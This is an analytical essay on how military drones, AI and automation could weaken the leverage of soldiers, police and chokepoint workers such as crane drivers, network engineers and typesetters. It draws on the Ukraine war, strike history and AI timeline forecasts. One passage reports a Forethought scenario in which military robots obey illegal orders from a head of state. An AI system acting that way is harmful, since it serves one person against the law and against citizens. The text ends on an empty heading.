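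Drones have helped Ukraine survive a severe shortage of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that many frontline units had only 50–60% of their authorised strength in February. About 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Withdrawal on that scale might have destroyed an army that relied on massed infantry. Ukraine replaced many of its missing soldiers with drones, ground robots, minefields and artillery. According to the Hoover Institution, a square kilometre of the active front now typically has fewer than 200 soldiers, of whom only 10 to 30 are infantry on the line.

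This is good evidence that machines can weaken the leverage of potential recruits. But analysts still put Ukraine's shortfall at 300,000 people, which suggests that recruits retain some leverage. When small groups of Russian troops slip into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and hold them. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who accepts that robots reduce casualties but says they cannot yet replace people at scale.

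### The people behind each drone

Attack drones have nobody on board, but they need pilots and many support staff. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* describes a Russian unit with 54 attack teams. The unit also has 46 people in maintenance, 26 in ordnance, 25 in transport and other support, 15 in signals and 12 in medical care. These 124 people amount to about 2.3 for each attack team, not counting the pilots.

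A support staff of that size can sustain a lot of firepower. Teams in Ukraine often use 10–15 drones a day, so 54 teams could use 540–810 a day. They would also need factories and lorries to replace the drones. In an interview reported by DroneXL (2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says his own unit combines 15 functions, including jamming, surveillance and making explosives.

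Most of the cheap drones in Ukraine have one operator each, which a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI describes as unusually efficient. It describes the supply of operators as the main constraint. Larger drones need far more people each. According to the commentary, some older models need up to 150–200, including maintenance and targeting crews.

Both armies are therefore recruiting people to fly drones. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia's drone units had 101,000 personnel in early April 2026 and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year. By June Russia had signed up only 14,500 people that year, about a fifth of its target, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026). These are Ukrainian claims about an enemy, so they may be wrong. Ukraine was forming its second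 new drone brigade in two months, according to unofficial sources cited in Stanovych's *Second drone brigade in two months* (2026).

Drones may give skilled pilots more leverage while reducing that of ordinary recruits. Ukraine's separate drone branch has 2.5% of the army's personnel but makes 35% of its hits, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. This comparison overstates the branch's relative effectiveness, since the other 97.5% include cooks and medics. But LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot rather than the system. An army would probably suffer more if a thousand experienced pilots refused to fly than if a thousand new infantry recruits refused to serve.

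One reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about military technology and political power, similarly argues that a state which depends on skilled drone pilots has to inspire a large class of young people to serve it. If AI flew the drones, according to the reply, the state would need only a small number of technology executives and their engineers. Pilots' leverage thus depends on how many drones one person can control. If each pilot could supervise a hundred, an army could keep its firepower without most of its pilots.

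### Current military programmes

Recent American programmes have given the armed forces more AI and drones, but they have not yet reduced the number of troops. Congress authorised about 1.3 million active-duty personnel for the 2026 financial year, roughly 26,000 more than for 2025.

The Pentagon's main office tool is GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than a million users within about two months. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by 82,940 people, or 10.7%, between December 2024 and January 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE's downsizing impacts at DOD*, but nearly all of them must have left before GenAI.mil could have replaced anyone. In the second half of 2025, 59% of those who left had taken deferred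 resignation.

The Pentagon has been less successful at buying drones in large numbers. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. In December 2025 the Pentagon invited companies to compete in a Drone Dominance Program worth about $1 billion. It planned to start with 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $5,000 each and eventually buy more than 300,000. At the rate Ukraine used drones in 2025, that total would last about six weeks. These drones need operators, so buying them creates military jobs unless the army cuts other units to staff them.

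On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army had already ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

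A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the joint Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the steps before then, which include instructions to the services on career fields for robotics, talks with Congress about new legal powers and the nomination of a commander by 7 January. None of these steps is a cut in personnel, and for now the command is creating new kinds of military job.

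China is pursuing similar technology, but outsiders know less about how much of it is in use. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that used the Chinese AI model DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The defence press has reported an order for nearly a million light attack drones to be delivered by 2026, but the government has not confirmed it. In January 2026 state television showed one soldier supervising a swarm of about 200 drones.

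If that ratio held in battle, it would reduce the need for pilots far more than anything in Ukraine has. But a demonstration without enemy jamming is weak evidence, and the drones would still need people to repair, arm and transport them. China's armed forces still have about two million active personnel. Their last large reduction, of 300,000, began in 2015, before any of these systems existed.

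### Police and internal security forces

Police or special internal forces usually confront a protest before the army does. Their work involves both watching people and using force against them, and AI can take over the watching much more easily.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 residents, and even more informers. Much of the employees' work was listening, reading and filing, which a small staff using AI could now do for a whole population. There is some evidence that AI surveillance helps control unrest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely.

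Even with surveillance, a government still needs people to make arrests. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime still fell after its armed forces did not act against a crowd of about 70,000 in Leipzig. Better information would help a government arrest organisers early, when it needed only a few willing officers, but would help much less once a crowd had formed.

Police machines that work among the public are still limited. New York's police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station from September 2023. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it, so it added to their work. The department withdrew it within months. Police in the Indian state of Haryana had more success with drones, which they used to drop tear gas on protesting farmers in February 2024. The drones let officers attack from a distance, but officers still had to fly them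 and guard the barricades.

Internal security forces may therefore be among the last to lose their leverage. But a ruler may not need to replace them if they are willing to obey. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the regime relied largely on people it had selected and organised for loyalty. Automation would matter most to a government that could not count on such people.

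International rules might do little to prevent armed forces from replacing soldiers with machines. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

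A rule that required a person to approve each attack would preserve some leverage, because that person could refuse. But the talks on new rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators widen the scope, the new rules will not apply where refusals by soldiers and police matter most to a country's own citizens.

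Compliance with such a rule would also be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear missiles. Inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable measurement exists for AI. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove the requirement with a software update.

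### Rulers who fear their own armies

Rulers who trust their army have no political reason to replace it with machines, but those who fear a coup have a strong one and already accept weaker armies for their own safety. The political scientist James Quinlivan described in 1999 how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built parallel forces to balance their regular armies. Rival forces tend to cooperate badly in war, and the ruler still has to trust the officers of each new guard unit. Machines that obeyed only the ruler could provide protection without either problem.

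*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* compares autonomous weapons to the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. Such police may have less sympathy for a crowd, and the essay suggests that machines would offer the same advantage on a larger scale.

Forethought describes how a democracy could end up with such machines without planning to. During a confrontation with a rival power, officials rush to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. To prevent this, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second recommendation will be harder to follow if countries put all their drones under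 one commander.

No army had robots like these in 2026. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but the robots would also have to become much more capable. A ruler who mainly fears a mutiny might adopt robots before generals want them, because he might accept ones that can guard a palace but can't yet beat an enemy army.

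The main objection is that machines would make the ruler dependent on other people. The people who perform Brovdi's 15 functions could refuse to work, and so could the Rubicon unit's 124 support staff. The Kyiv Independent reports that Brovdi doubts Russia can command its drone force remotely and centrally, so even a ruler with thousands of drones would probably need officers near the front.

Suppliers can also have leverage. Russian units had been using smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry blocked unregistered terminals in Ukraine, which disrupted Russian communications along the front. A ruler who relied on foreign chips, models or satellites to control the population would risk being cut off too.

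This dependence restrains a ruler more when a refusal takes effect quickly. A walkout by repair crews may come too late, because drones that are already charged can still fly that night and a crisis can end within hours. South Korea's martial law lasted only six. An engineer who controls the communications network or the access keys could ground every drone at once. But there would be few such engineers, as with the specialists left in a mostly automated office, so they would be easier to bribe or threaten than a whole army.

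Others who replied to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* object that robots could win a battle and still fail to control a country. A hostile population can sabotage mines, roads and power lines, and one commenter argues that no practical number of robots could protect them all unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel the inhabitants. Another answers that a ruler who lives off mines and automated factories needs much less cooperation than one who governs a modern workforce. The disagreement is partly about labour, because a ruler who kills or expels the population loses workers he still needs, unless AI has already replaced them.

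## Automation aimed at workers who can stop a whole system

A ruler whose drones depend on a few network engineers has good reason to automate the engineers' work next. Port operators and newspaper owners have had a similar motive, because a small group of their workers held a chokepoint, a position from which they could stop everyone else's work. If employers automated chokepoints first, workers as a whole could lose much of their leverage while most of them still had jobs.

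### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint has few workers, no quick substitute for them and many industries that depend on what they do. In May 1974, power-station workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply as part of a strike against a power-sharing government of unionists and nationalists. The government collapsed within two weeks. Paramilitary roadblocks also kept people from work, but the British army could clear a roadblock much more easily than run a power station.

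Workers don't need rare skills to stop a whole system. The historian John Womack, whom Moody (2023) discusses in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, thinks their power comes from working where one process meets another. His example is the cleaners and maintenance staff of a tall office building, which soon becomes unusable without them.

A strategic position is of little use to workers who can't organise. Katy Fox-Hodess, who has studied Latin American dockworkers, finds that port unions tend to be weak in countries where other unions are weak. She also argues that the state is more likely to intervene in more strategic industries. Moody gives two American examples of such intervention. President George W. Bush used the Taft-Hartley Act against West Coast dockworkers in 2002, and the Biden administration later denied railway workers the right to strike.

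### Measuring who can stop whom

Input-output tables, which list how much each industry buys from every other, offer one way to find chokepoints. Perrone (1983), in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, belongs to a pair of studies that used such tables for Italy to estimate how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. A simplified table for three industries, with sales per day, shows the idea:

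| Seller | To freight | To factories | To shops | To households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 0 | €6m | €4m | 0 | €10m |
| Factories | 0 | 0 | €70m | €30m | €100m |
| Shops | 0 | 0 | 0 | €150m | €150m |

Suppose that no industry can run without its suppliers. A freight strike would then cost factories and shops all the value they add, which is their sales minus their purchases. That is €94 million a day for factories and €76 million for shops, or €170 million in total. If freight has 1,000 workers, the loss is €170,000 a day for each striker. Factories sell seven times as much to other industries as freight does, but a strike by 10,000 factory workers would cost the shops €76 million a day, or €7,600 for each striker. A strike by shop workers would leave factories and freight with all their supplies, though not with all their customers.

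These figures are upper limits. If foreign lorries could carry half the freight, the loss would halve, and if factories and shops held two weeks' stock, a ten-day strike would cost them little. Input-output tables record what an industry spends on a supplier but don't show whether it could manage without one, so researchers need separate evidence on stocks and substitutes.

According to Moody, Perrone found, contrary to his expectations, that workers' positions had some effect on wages but little on how readily they went on strike. Moody suggests that employers may have raised wages in response to the threat of a strike alone. Strike statistics could therefore miss some of the most powerful groups.

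*The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977* (Wallace, Rubin and Griffin, 1989) applied the idea to American industries. But a port's accountants and crane drivers work in the same industry, and only the drivers can keep a ship from unloading. *Structural Leverage at Work* (2026), a conference paper, proposes measuring occupations instead, by combining US input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs. It looks at how much other work lies downstream of an occupation, how central the occupation is in the network, and whether it connects parts of the network that have few other links between them.

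### Why employers might automate these jobs first

Suppose a logistics company employs 100 crane drivers at €100,000 a year each and 100 warehouse packers at €40,000. The packers never strike, but the drivers strike about once every five years, and each strike costs the company €10 million, or €2 million a year on average.

| Per year | Crane drivers | Packers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | €10m | €4m |
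| Strike losses avoided | €2m | 0 |
| Cost of machines | €11m | €3.9m |
| Company's gain | €1m | €0.1m |

If the company considered only wages, it would automate the packing and keep the drivers. If it also considers strikes, it gains ten times as much from replacing the drivers as from automating the packing, even though the machines that replace them cost almost three times as much.

Part of the wage saving comes at the drivers' expense. If they could earn only €70,000 elsewhere, together they would lose €3 million a year, three times the company's gain. Economists call the extra €30,000 a rent, meaning pay above what a worker could get in another job, excluding any reward for special skill or unpleasant conditions.

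Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation tends to target jobs that pay rents. In their model, a firm that could automate two tasks equally easily would start with the one where it pays the higher rent. They tested this on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. For each group, they estimated the share of tasks lost to automation between 1980 and 2016, based on the spread of robots, specialised software and machinery in each industry and on who did the routine work there.

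Average wages fell by about 20%, relative to other groups, in groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks. Within these groups, the falls were largest between about the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, and smaller at the bottom and the very top. We would expect this pattern if automation had removed many of the best jobs open to, say, men without a degree, and pushed those men into ordinary jobs.

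Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this interpretation by measuring rents more directly, using pay differences between jobs for similar people, pay lost after layoffs, and quit rates. The estimates imply that the automated jobs had paid 19% to 45% more than the workers' alternatives (35% in the central estimate). Losing these rents explains about a fifth of the fall in the affected groups' relative wages. It also offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation, because people moved to jobs where they produced less. In an MIT news article about the research, Acemoglu offers this as one possible reason why US productivity has grown slowly despite so many new patents.

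The results fit the idea that employers automate chokepoints early, but they don't establish it. Workers can earn rents because of a licence, a union contract or an employer who pays well to discourage shirking, and many of these workers could not stop anything beyond their own workshop. The estimates also assume that automation in this period affected only routine tasks.

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) deals more directly with employers' exposure to strikes. A car maker can't easily resell a press built to stamp one kind of body panel, so it loses a lot if workers leave the press idle. The paper compares robot installations in 18 industries across OECD countries from 1993 to 2015, and treats a scarcity of second-hand equipment as a sign that an industry has such sunk costs. In those industries, stronger constitutional labour rights, stronger employee representation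 and wider coverage by union agreements were each associated with about 0.2–0.4 more new robots per thousand workers. The paper found no such link for union membership.

Presidente cautions that the relationship may not be causal, and cites a German study in which robots displaced fewer workers in areas with more union members. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *From Resistance to Collaboration* that unionisation held back AI investment at listed US companies, especially where workers felt insecure, but that unions could also increase the value companies got from it. Their results are compatible with Presidente's if unions make replacing workers both more attractive and more difficult.

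Employers bear only part of the cost of a chokepoint strike. In the three-industry example, the freight companies would lose €10 million a day and their customers €170 million. A government that worries about the customers may therefore have a stronger motive to subsidise automation than employers have to buy it.

### The self-acting mule

The spinning mule, which drew out and twisted cotton into yarn, gave a few skilled men control of a process that supplied the weavers. After Parliament legalised unions in 1824, spinners in the Manchester area went on strike. Mill owners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that needed less of their skill and strength, and he patented it in 1825. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) notes that spinners' wages had not been rising beforehand, so the strike explains the timing better than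 labour costs do.

Aurich and Dittmar also tested whether the mule was part of a pattern. They counted reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1850 and compared them with patents in the same industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2% more patents across all industries and 2.3% more in textiles. The link in textiles was much stronger after 1824, when each report was associated with a further 7.6% more patents. Controlling for wages and output hardly changed the results. But patents only record inventions, and mill owners could take many years to install them.

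The mule shows how large that difference can be. Conflict seems to have caused its invention, and owners wanted to use it to replace expensive and unruly men with women and children. According to *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labour in Mule Spinning* (Tertzakian, 2024), this largely did not happen. Historians disagree about why. The men's unions may have kept others out, the men may have been better at supervising their assistants, or reorganising the mills may have cost too much. The men's bargaining position still suffered, since wages on the older mules fell after the new one appeared.

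Technology can also cause strikes. In *More Power to the People*, Enflo, Molinder and Karlsson followed 2,487 Swedish parishes as electricity spread between 1900 and 1920, and found that strikes increased after it arrived. Workers who had lost their jobs to electrical machinery were unlikely to start the strikes. A simple correlation between strikes and machines is therefore weak evidence of which came first.

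### The air traffic controllers' strike

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. President Reagan gave them two days to return, then dismissed more than 11,000. The government had planned for the strike. It kept most flights going by limiting how many aircraft could fly and using supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had stayed at work. The strike failed, but the government took years to rebuild the workforce.

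Automation came later and achieved much less. Within months of the strike, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a modernisation plan that included a system meant to let each controller handle more aircraft. The strike may have made this system more attractive, but the agency had been planning to replace its computers anyway. The FAA abandoned much of the system in 1994, after long delays and cost overruns.

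Air traffic controllers could still disrupt air travel decades later. On 25 January 2019, five weeks into a government shutdown that had left them unpaid, about ten controllers at two centres stayed at home. The FAA briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and later that same day politicians agreed to end the shutdown. The politicians were under other pressures too, but the absence of ten federal employees in almost any other job would probably have mattered less.

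### Containers and the ports

The trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent his first container ship from Newark to Houston in April 1956. Loading loose cargo by hand cost nearly $6 a ton, and McLean reckoned that containers cut this to about 16 cents. That saving was reason enough for shipping companies to switch, even without strikes, and the West Coast docks had been fairly peaceful since a long strike in 1948. Labour conflict was probably a minor cause of containerisation, although the work rules that dockworkers had won in earlier disputes made loading by hand more expensive.

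The dockworkers' leverage mattered more for the terms they got for accepting the change. In 1960 the West Coast union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to give up many of its work rules and let employers bring in machinery. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers, but made no such promise to casual workers.

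Containers eventually eliminated most dock jobs but made the remaining workers more critical to the flow of cargo, as the weak-link model would predict. In 2002, about 10,500 dockworkers handled the cargo of 29 West Coast ports. Employers locked them out for ten days, and so many ships were waiting offshore that the president intervened.

Automation provoked the most recent conflict on the East and Gulf coasts. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association broke off contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that checked lorries in and out without union members. In October tens of thousands of dockworkers struck for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. An agreement in January 2025 ruled out fully automated equipment and required employers to add jobs with some new semi-automated cranes. The contract protects dockworkers until 2030, but by raising wages it also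 increases what employers could save by automating after that.

### Humanoid robots in car plants

In January 2026 Hyundai presented plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its car plant in Georgia from 2028. Hyundai's union in South Korea replied that no such robot would enter its members' workplaces without an agreement. The union had held its first strikes in seven years in September 2025. Those strikes can't have started the project, because Hyundai had bought control of Boston Dynamics in 2021.

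The choice of plant may matter more, because the Georgia workers have no union that could veto the robots while Hyundai develops them. If the robots worked well there, Hyundai would have a proven substitute for workers when it bargained with the Korean union. This is still a plan, however. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that evidence on robots and jobs mostly concerns conventional industrial machines, not humanoids, and that adoption also depends on whether workers accept the robots.

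### Workers who delayed automation or sold their consent

New York's newspaper typesetters held off automation for a quarter of a century. Their union first demanded control of any new machine, then attached expensive rules to its use (Parker 2022, *Adapt or Resist?*). By the mid-1950s, newspapers elsewhere in the country had about 3,000 machines for setting type from punched tape, while New York's dailies had none in their composing rooms. A 1961 agreement required publishers to train twice as many operators as they needed, for 70 weeks on full pay.

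The typesetters then stopped the city's daily papers for 114 days in 1962–63, and in 1965 they won a veto over automated equipment. They enforced the veto by holding union meetings during working hours, which took up 17 hours of each day at the *New York Times* in 1970. But the *Long Island Star-Journal* said it would go out of business unless it could automate, and it closed for good when the union went on strike in 1968.

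The typesetters lost their leverage quickly once a publisher had a working substitute. By 1974 the *Daily News* had installed phototypesetting machines and had staff outside the union to run them. When the typesetters walked out, other unions crossed their picket line and the paper kept publishing. The typesetters settled after 16 days. Even so, they got lifetime jobs, better pensions and early-retirement bonuses of up to $15,000 in return for their consent, and 96% voted for the deal. Because the papers hired no new typesetters, the local union slowly died out.

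In January 2016, dockworkers in Rotterdam stopped the busiest container port outside Asia for 24 hours over plans to automate it. After more strikes, they let the plans go ahead in return for job guarantees until 2020.

Parker argues that unions representing a single occupation tend to resist automation because all their members face the same threat, while unions with many occupations tend to accept it because members whose jobs are safe may benefit from a more profitable employer. American unions' current position on AI resembles the second approach. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that they mostly see potential benefits but want workers to have a say.

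Accepting the automation of a minority's jobs could be a poor bargain for a broad union if those workers can stop the whole system. A union of 10,000 warehouse workers and 100 crane drivers might accept the automation of the crane drivers' jobs in exchange for a pay rise, then find that its next strike no longer stops the ships. Workers with this power can also weaken solidarity. The historian Nelson Lichtenstein, whom Moody quotes, describes how wildcat strikes at General Motors after 1937 helped well-placed workers but could lead to layoffs in other departments.

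### Chokepoints in the AI supply chain

The people who run data centres, power supplies and chip factories could disrupt firms, agencies and armies at the same time, but some refusals to work would take effect much sooner than others.

Chip making has some of the narrowest chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. But a strike at either company would delay new data centres without switching off existing ones. Stocks can also cover a short stoppage. In September 2024 a hurricane closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply much of the very pure quartz needed to make chips. They restarted within weeks, before a serious shortage developed. Chip factories can also run for some time with few people. When thousands of Samsung Electronics workers went on strike in July 2024,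 the company reported no disruption to production, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the strike's effects.

Data centres need many electricians and builders during construction but relatively few staff afterwards, and a large operator can move work from one site to another. Technicians who replace broken servers at a single site therefore have limited leverage. Network engineers may have much more, because a few people with the right access could presumably disconnect an operator's data centres from one another and from the internet. A faulty command during maintenance did this accidentally to Facebook in October 2021. Its services were down for about six hours, partly because the fault also disabled the tools engineers needed to repair it.

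Electricity workers could also act quickly, as they did in Northern Ireland. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, but these usually last hours or days. Some AI companies are building gas power plants beside their data centres. These companies then depend less on public grid staff and more on turbine technicians and pipeline operators, who are also few.

Companies and governments control many of these chokepoints more firmly than workers do. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, while TSMC has long operated without a union. A state can use this control against a foreign rival, but it does little for citizens whose own government and AI suppliers are on the same side. Those citizens would need the engineers and technicians to refuse to cooperate.

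Those employees have the same problem as the crane drivers, because their leverage gives their employer a reason to replace them. An AI company that feared a walkout by its network engineers would also be better placed than any port operator to replace its workers, since it makes the likely substitute itself.

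## Forecasts of which domain is automated first

AI companies may be able to replace their own researchers before anyone can replace crane drivers, caseworkers or soldiers. Several groups have forecast when AI will match researchers and office workers, but hardly anyone has done the same for soldiers and officials. The forecasts are also hard to compare because they can refer to when AI is able to do a job, when employers use it for that job, or when employers no longer need their staff. Staff lose their leverage only at that last point.

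### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and so be able to do all white-collar work.

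These dates are based mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They have since forecast that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method used.

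A company that had reached this point might still need its human researchers. Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units of research, AI alone produces 70 and people alone produce 40. The company would rather lose the people than the AI, but a walkout would still reduce its output by 30 units. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a similar milestone, "Automated Coder", which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That company, too, might still need its engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expected the milestone to be reached by mid-2028, having previously said late 2029.

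Other experts expect AI to match office workers much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when commercially available AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually accurate records, gave a median of 2047.

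The forecast's cost limit makes it harder to apply to leverage. An insurer would not normally replace its claims handlers with AI that cost five times as much, but a ruler who expected his officials to disobey might well pay that much to replace them.

The panel answered in April and May, and seems to have underestimated how fast AI was improving. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a good reason to doubt the panel's short-term forecasts, but weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for every kind of office work.

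An older survey shows how much such forecasts can depend on wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should have been close together. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they are a reason not to put much trust in any single date.

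### Forecasts of employment

Forecasts of employment suggest a much slower change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters to imagine rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. Under those conditions, experts expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of this fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

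On this forecast, most adults would still be in the labour force 20 years after AI could do most of their work. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay adoption. They also found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expected it to arrive at different times. So even if everyone accepted the AI Futures Project's dates, they would still disagree widely about when firms could do without people.

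Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of public forecasts on a prediction website, predicts that US employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Official projections show employment growing by about 3% over a decade. The Hub's forecasts vary widely by occupation. The first round, described in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, predicted that employment would fall by 17.2% by 2035 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grow by 4.6% in the least exposed.

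Patrick Molgaard, one of the site's professional forecasters, thinks jobs could disappear more slowly than AI's abilities suggest. His example is photo processing workers, whose number took from 2010 to 2015 to halve even though digital cameras had made their work nearly obsolete.

Like the surveys of firms, none of these forecasts covers how long an employer could keep going if its staff walked out.

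### Forecasts for robots, soldiers, police and officials

Robot makers are fairly cautious about when their robots will be versatile. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that truly versatile humanoid robots could be five to ten years away (2031 to 2036) if development is slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). Wang has a commercial reason to be optimistic, so the later date is worth taking seriously.

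Manufacturing could add a further delay. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots are physical objects, whereas software can be copied. A contributor to Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* similarly notes that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. If factories made 500,000 a year, it would take 14 years if each robot replaced one worker, or seven if each could work two shifts. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think a shortage of robots might temporarily benefit manual workers at the expense of office workers.

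Armies might start using humanoid robots sooner. The head of a company testing them in Ukraine said they could be used in war as early as 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). But an army can send a few robots into battle and still need as many soldiers.

Forecasters expect the number of police to grow. In December 2026, Metaculus forecast that US law enforcement jobs would be 1.3% above their 2025 level in 2030 and 3.1% above it in 2035, down from forecasts of 1.7% and 7.1% six months earlier. In Metaculus' *Law Enforcement*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky argues that AI will help officers with investigations and paperwork but is unlikely to take over physical intervention. Another contributor thinks that society would never accept automated police, and that job losses caused by AI will make unrest more likely. If unrest does increase, governments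 would depend more on their police while other workers were losing leverage.

There seems to be no comparable forecast of when an army could do without soldiers, or a ministry without officials. The Metaculus questions use US employment statistics, which leave out military jobs and count government and private-sector clerks together. Military forecasts are often about weapons. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, a 2022 report, collected 30 experts' forecasts of how 12 technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China up to 2040. A weapon could be ready long before it reduced the number of people an army needed.

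In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. A government could use these tools while still relying on human soldiers and officials, so the estimate is not a forecast of when either group will lose its leverage.

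### The order of events in three scenarios

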